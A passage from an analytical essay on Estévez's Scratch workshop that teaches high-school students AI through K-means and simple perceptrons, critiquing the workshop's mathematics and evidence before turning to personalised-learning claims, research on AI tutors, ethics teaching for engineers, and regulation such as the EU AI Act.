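The workshop has a civic purpose. Estevez and colleagues argue that people who understand AI can find their way in a digital world and join the debate about how society should and should not use it. They want to dispel the image of AI as the killer machines of *Terminator*, and would rather students notice the rules behind real systems than memorise anything.

The workshop lasts about an hour and a half, and students work in pairs. Teachers spend 15 to 20 minutes explaining AI and the aim of the workshop, and another 10 explaining the algorithms. The pairs then have 20 minutes to complete a clustering program and 40 minutes to complete two neural networks. The teachers supply most of the code, with gaps for the students to fill, and hand out the finished programs at the end.

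The clustering program uses K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into K groups. It places the points and K centres at random on the screen, and the students supply the formula for the distance between a point and a centre. The program assigns each point to its nearest centre and gives it that centre's colour. With centres at (0, 0) and (100, 0), a point at (40, 30) is 50 units from the first and about 67 from the second, so it goes to the first. In the full algorithm, each centre then moves to the average position of its points, and the program repeats both steps until nothing changes. The preprint describes only the assignment step, so the groups depend on the centres' random starting positions.

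### One rule, two behaviours

The first neural network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and a weight for each. It multiplies the inputs by their weights, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum is at least 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. Students first train it on AND, which requires a 1 only when both inputs are 1, and then on OR, which requires a 1 when at least one input is 1. After each example the program adjusts both weights:

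new weight = old weight + input × learning rate × error.

The error is the desired output minus the actual one, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. In this example, both weights start at 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.2. For AND, the network already correctly outputs 0 for the inputs (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). For (1,1) the sum is 0.6, so it outputs 0 when it should output 1. The error is 1, and each weight rises by 1 × 0.2 × 1 to 0.5. The sum for (1,1) is now exactly 1, and the network has learned AND after one update.

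OR takes longer, because each weight has to reach 1 on its own. The example (1,0) raises only the first weight, since the second input is 0, and (0,1) raises only the second. If the program takes the examples in the order (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1), both weights are 0.5 after the first round, then 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.1.

| Inputs | Desired for AND | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Desired for OR | Sum with weights 1.1 and 1.1 |
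|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 2.2 |

The code is the same in both cases and only the examples differ, so students can watch training produce behaviour that nobody programmed. If a student switches the trained OR network back to AND, both weights fall to 0.9 and stop there. Weights of 0.5 and 0.9 also compute AND, just as three settings of the bank's formula fitted the same records.

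A teacher could use the same program to show how bias gets in, although the preprint doesn't suggest it. In this example, the first input is a steady income, the second is savings, and a bank wants to lend to anyone who has at least one of them. The bank's records happen to include only people with both or neither. Training starts with weights of 0.3 and 0.3 and stops at 0.5 and 0.5, where the network makes no errors on the records. It then refuses everyone who has just one of the two, even though the records are accurate and the arithmetic is correct.

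The second network is less successful. It has three inputs, a hidden layer of two neurons and one output neuron, but the equations in the preprint apply no threshold or other function in the hidden layer. The two layers therefore collapse into one weighted sum:

N₃ = (W₁W₄)X₁ + (W₂W₄)X₂ + (W₃W₅)X₃.

The extra layer adds nothing that a single neuron couldn't do. The threshold is also wrong, because the network outputs 1 whenever the sum is 0 or more. It therefore always outputs 1 for (0,0,0), where both AND and OR require 0. Training can't fix this, because every correction is multiplied by an input or by a hidden neuron's value, and these are all zero for that example. The actual Scratch program may work better. One of the gaps for students to fill is an update to "B₂", which the equations never define but is probably a bias term. A bias term would let the network output 0 for (0,0,0), but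 the hidden layer would still be redundant.

### What the evaluation found

The preprint reports no measurements of learning, which Estevez and colleagues left to future work with education researchers. For the journal version, *Gentle Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for High-School Students Using Scratch*, Estevez, Garate and Grana (2019) used questionnaires before and after the workshop, whose participants were 37 high-school students on a technology track. They called the results of these "preliminary experiments" encouraging and concluded that the students came away with a more realistic idea of AI's benefits and limits.

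This evidence is modest. If half of 37 students gave some answer, the 95 per cent confidence interval for students like them would run from about 34 to 66 per cent. Students on a technology track are also an easy audience, whereas the preprint's concern is young people who mistrust science. A questionnaire at the end of a session can't measure whether anyone will judge a real system better a year later. The follow-up paper, *Expansion of an Evidence-Based Workshop for Teaching of Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2021), says that the workshop "already proved its evidence" for demystifying AI. That claim is too strong for evidence that the journal version calls preliminary.

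In an independent review, *Designing AI Learning Experiences for K-12*, Zhou, Van Brummelen and Lin (2020) checked 49 school AI courses and tools against a list of 17 competencies. They credited Estévez's workshop with six, including learning from data, the steps of machine learning and programming, but not with ethics, critical interpretation of data, or AI's strengths and weaknesses. This suggests that students may have missed those topics. Only 13 of the 49 covered ethics, so leaving it out was common at the time. The omission of AI's strengths and weaknesses is more awkward, because the workshop was meant to give students a realistic view of AI.

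### Whether the mathematics makes better judges

Estévez's case for the workshop assumes that people who understand how simple algorithms work will be better judges of AI. Some evidence supports this. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in 2025 that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, partly because it seemed magical to them. A student who has trained a network with two weights is less likely to think AI is magic. But less enthusiasm does not necessarily mean better judgement, because a person who rejects a good tool has also misjudged it.

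A more direct test went against the assumption. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula and weights, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a simple formula were better at working out what the model would predict. But when the model was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting the mistake. The researchers suspected that the extra detail overloaded them. Data scientists had similar trouble in a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, where they often misread and too readily trusted tools meant to help them understand their models.

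Neither study tested school students, and a course could teach people how to look for errors as well as how to use formulas. *AI + Ethics Curricula for Middle School Youth* argues that traditional programming and digital skills will not be enough and that students must also learn to criticise AI systems. Some recent courses have tried to teach that kind of reasoning. *A Structured Unplugged Approach for Foundational AI Literacy in Primary Education* (2025) evaluated one that teaches AI without computers. Afterwards, 56.52 per cent of pupils gave valid reasons for their answers, compared with 9.5 per cent in the initial questionnaire. The rise is large, but the percentages appear to represent 13 pupils out of 23 and 2 out of 21, and the later figure comes from exercises rather than the same questionnaire.

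Erbaş and Topçubaşı (2026), in *When AI Is—and Is Not—Needed*, used a stronger design with 93 third-graders. For eight weeks, 46 of them solved design problems with LEGO while the other 47 had ordinary lessons. The researchers wanted to know whether the children could tell machine learning from fixed rules, reason about training data and errors, and decide whether a problem needs AI at all. These skills are closer to what a citizen needs than knowing how to update a weight. But because the comparison group had no AI lessons, the study can't show whether this approach works better than one like Estévez's. To test that, researchers would have to give one group the Scratch exercises and another an equally long lesson on checking a system's errors, then ask both to find the fault in an unfamiliar system. No such trial of his workshop has turned up.

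### Myth and evidence in personalised learning

On 29 April 2026 Estévez gave a non-mathematical talk about AI in education. His subject was personalised learning, the idea that software can fit teaching to each student. This approach is popular where he works. Earlier that month, Universidad de Deusto's *Adimen Digitala 2025–2029* (2026) described a Basque education plan worth 271.6 million euros and a round table whose speakers all agreed that AI should help personalise learning. The slides published by HEInnovate describe Estévez as a contributor to an expert group on the ethics of AI in education who also helps to introduce AI teaching systems in Spanish schools.

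According to HEInnovate's summary, Estévez noted that researchers have no agreed definition of personalised learning, which makes it hard to say what anyone is promising or whether they have delivered it. He called today's tutoring systems "Skinner 2.0", after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who broke lessons into small steps and rewarded each correct answer. He said every student follows the same path through the same material, and the software changes only the speed. He thinks this leaves little room for creative problem-solving or for students to choose their own direction.

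The description fits some products better than others. Many tutoring systems choose the next exercise based on a student's mistakes, and a chatbot can explain the same idea in several ways. But his worry about direction still applies, because a system can adapt how it teaches and still allow only one outcome.

His main evidence is about how much tutoring improves results. In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that one-to-one tutoring raised results by two standard deviations ("two sigma"), enough to lift an average student above about 98 per cent of a conventionally taught class. Later research found a much smaller effect. According to the summary, human tutoring raises results by about 0.8 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above about 79 per cent of the class, and current AI tutors achieve roughly the same. Estévez's slide is more cautious, quoting Wayne Holmes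 and Ilkka Tuomi, who put the effect of human tutoring below one standard deviation and say that *some* systems have already matched it.

Estévez concludes that AI personalisation has less potential than its supporters often claim. He is right about those who promise two sigma. But the same figures favour AI tutors, since few changes to schooling have an effect close to 0.8, and a human tutor for every student would cost far more than software. The figures are also hard to reconcile with "Skinner 2.0", because if systems that only change the pace do as well as human tutors, changing the pace must help a lot. One possible explanation is that the trials mostly tested what the systems taught, so they could have missed the creativity and independence that Estévez cares about.

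His evidence on size also predates most research on chatbots, which has produced mixed results. Sanz (2025), in *Ventajas y desventajas de la IA en la educación* ("Advantages and disadvantages of AI in education"), examines recent AI tutors and lists mental laziness and dependence among the risks. In an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on the chatbot's design. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later did 17 per cent worse in an exam without it than students who had practised with no AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this drop. At Harvard, Greg Kestin and colleagues found that physics students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active class on the same material.

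Estévez's other example is AltSchool, a Californian start-up that raised 174 million dollars for small schools built around data and personalised lessons. Max Ventilla, a former Google executive, founded it and Mark Zuckerberg invested, but according to the summary, Zuckerberg started it in 2013 and it shut down in 2019. According to the headline of the Forbes article cited in the summary, the company gave up on schools to focus on technology. The mistake may be the organisers' rather than Estévez's. A school can teach well and still lose money, so AltSchool's failure is better evidence about its business than about how well its pupils learned.

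He recommends using AI where it adds real value: to translate for students who don't know the language of instruction, to support those with special needs, and to take over some of teachers' administration and preparation. These suggestions are sensible, but the summary cites no studies for them, so he seems to have required less evidence for the uses he likes than for personalised learning.

### Ethics for engineers

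Searches found no text or talk in which Estévez discusses ethics in the training of engineers. The titles of his papers on university teaching mention sustainable building and an informatics project. The case that follows therefore comes from other people.

In *El valor de la ética aplicada en los estudios de ingeniería* ("The value of applied ethics in engineering studies"), Terrones Rodríguez and Rocha Bernardi (2024) criticize the European Commission and the Spanish government for promoting trustworthy AI without a specific plan for teaching ethics to the people who build it. They borrow Joseph Herkert's distinction between *microethics*, which concerns the choices of individual engineers, and *macroethics*, which concerns the effects of technology on society and the profession's responsibility for them. For example, an engineer faces a microethical problem if she finds that a triage model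 misses most seriously ill rural patients and her manager wants to ship it on Friday. Whether a health service should use such a model to cope with a bed shortage is a macroethical question. They want engineering courses to put more effort into macroethics.

It is much less clear which teaching changes what engineers do. Andrew McNamara and colleagues (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas from software work. Telling some of them to consider their profession's code of ethics made no detectable difference to their answers. A longer discussion may do more. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2020) assigned university students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving, then looked at what they bought on campus. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and hardly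 changed in the other. But choosing lunch is very different from deciding whether to launch a product, and the students had no manager pressing them to buy meat.

These results support teaching ethics through technical assignments. A lecturer who already sets an assignment on classifying patients could require students to report missed cases for each group, explain which errors they chose to reduce, and write a warning for the hospital. Students would practise the check that the developers of Miren's model should have run. Terrones Rodríguez and Rocha Bernardi add that engineers under pressure to deliver quickly have little time for ethical reflection. A course can't fix that, but an employer can by refusing to release a model until someone has done the check.

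### Teaching people and fixing institutions

One objection to education as a remedy is that it makes individuals deal with problems that institutions created and could solve more easily. Air safety, for example, does not depend on teaching passengers metallurgy. The hospital would still have sent Miren home even if she had completed every exercise in the Scratch workshop. Education also reaches people unevenly. According to HEInnovate's background note for the April webinar, 43 per cent of secondary students in the EU lack basic digital proficiency, so a safeguard that depends on users' knowledge would fail many of the people who most need it.

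The objection is right that safety checks belong with the organisations that hold the data and can withdraw a system. But it applies only to proposals for education instead of rules, and Estévez does not propose that. The Scratch preprint says that society and politicians need to regulate what AI systems may do, and it presents education as preparation for the debate about that regulation.

Rules also depend on people who can carry them out. As adopted, the EU's AI Act requires organisations that supply or use AI to make sure their staff know enough about it, although in November 2025 the Commission proposed that governments should only encourage this, not require it. The Act also classes AI that assesses students as high-risk, which gives schools and universities that use it legal duties. Head teachers who buy such a system need to know what to ask the supplier, and students who suspect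 an unfair mark need to know they can complain.

Schools face the same problem when they teach about AI. At the webinar, Kirke Kasari of Estonia's ProgeTiger programme, which promotes technology education in schools, argued that lasting change can't depend on the enthusiasm of individual teachers. A 2023 evaluation found that the programme had reached most Estonian schools but that their engagement was shallow. Over eight years it had spent about 3 million euros on equipment for some 700 institutions, roughly 4,300 euros each. ProgeTiger now also trains school leaders and gives whole schools a mentor for a year. In the Basque Country, BAIC, the region's AI centre, offers students in the last two years of school, who are about the age of Estévez's workshop students, a session with an expert on the ethics of using AI in class. The session can start a discussion, but the school still has to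 decide which systems it will use and who will answer a student's complaint.
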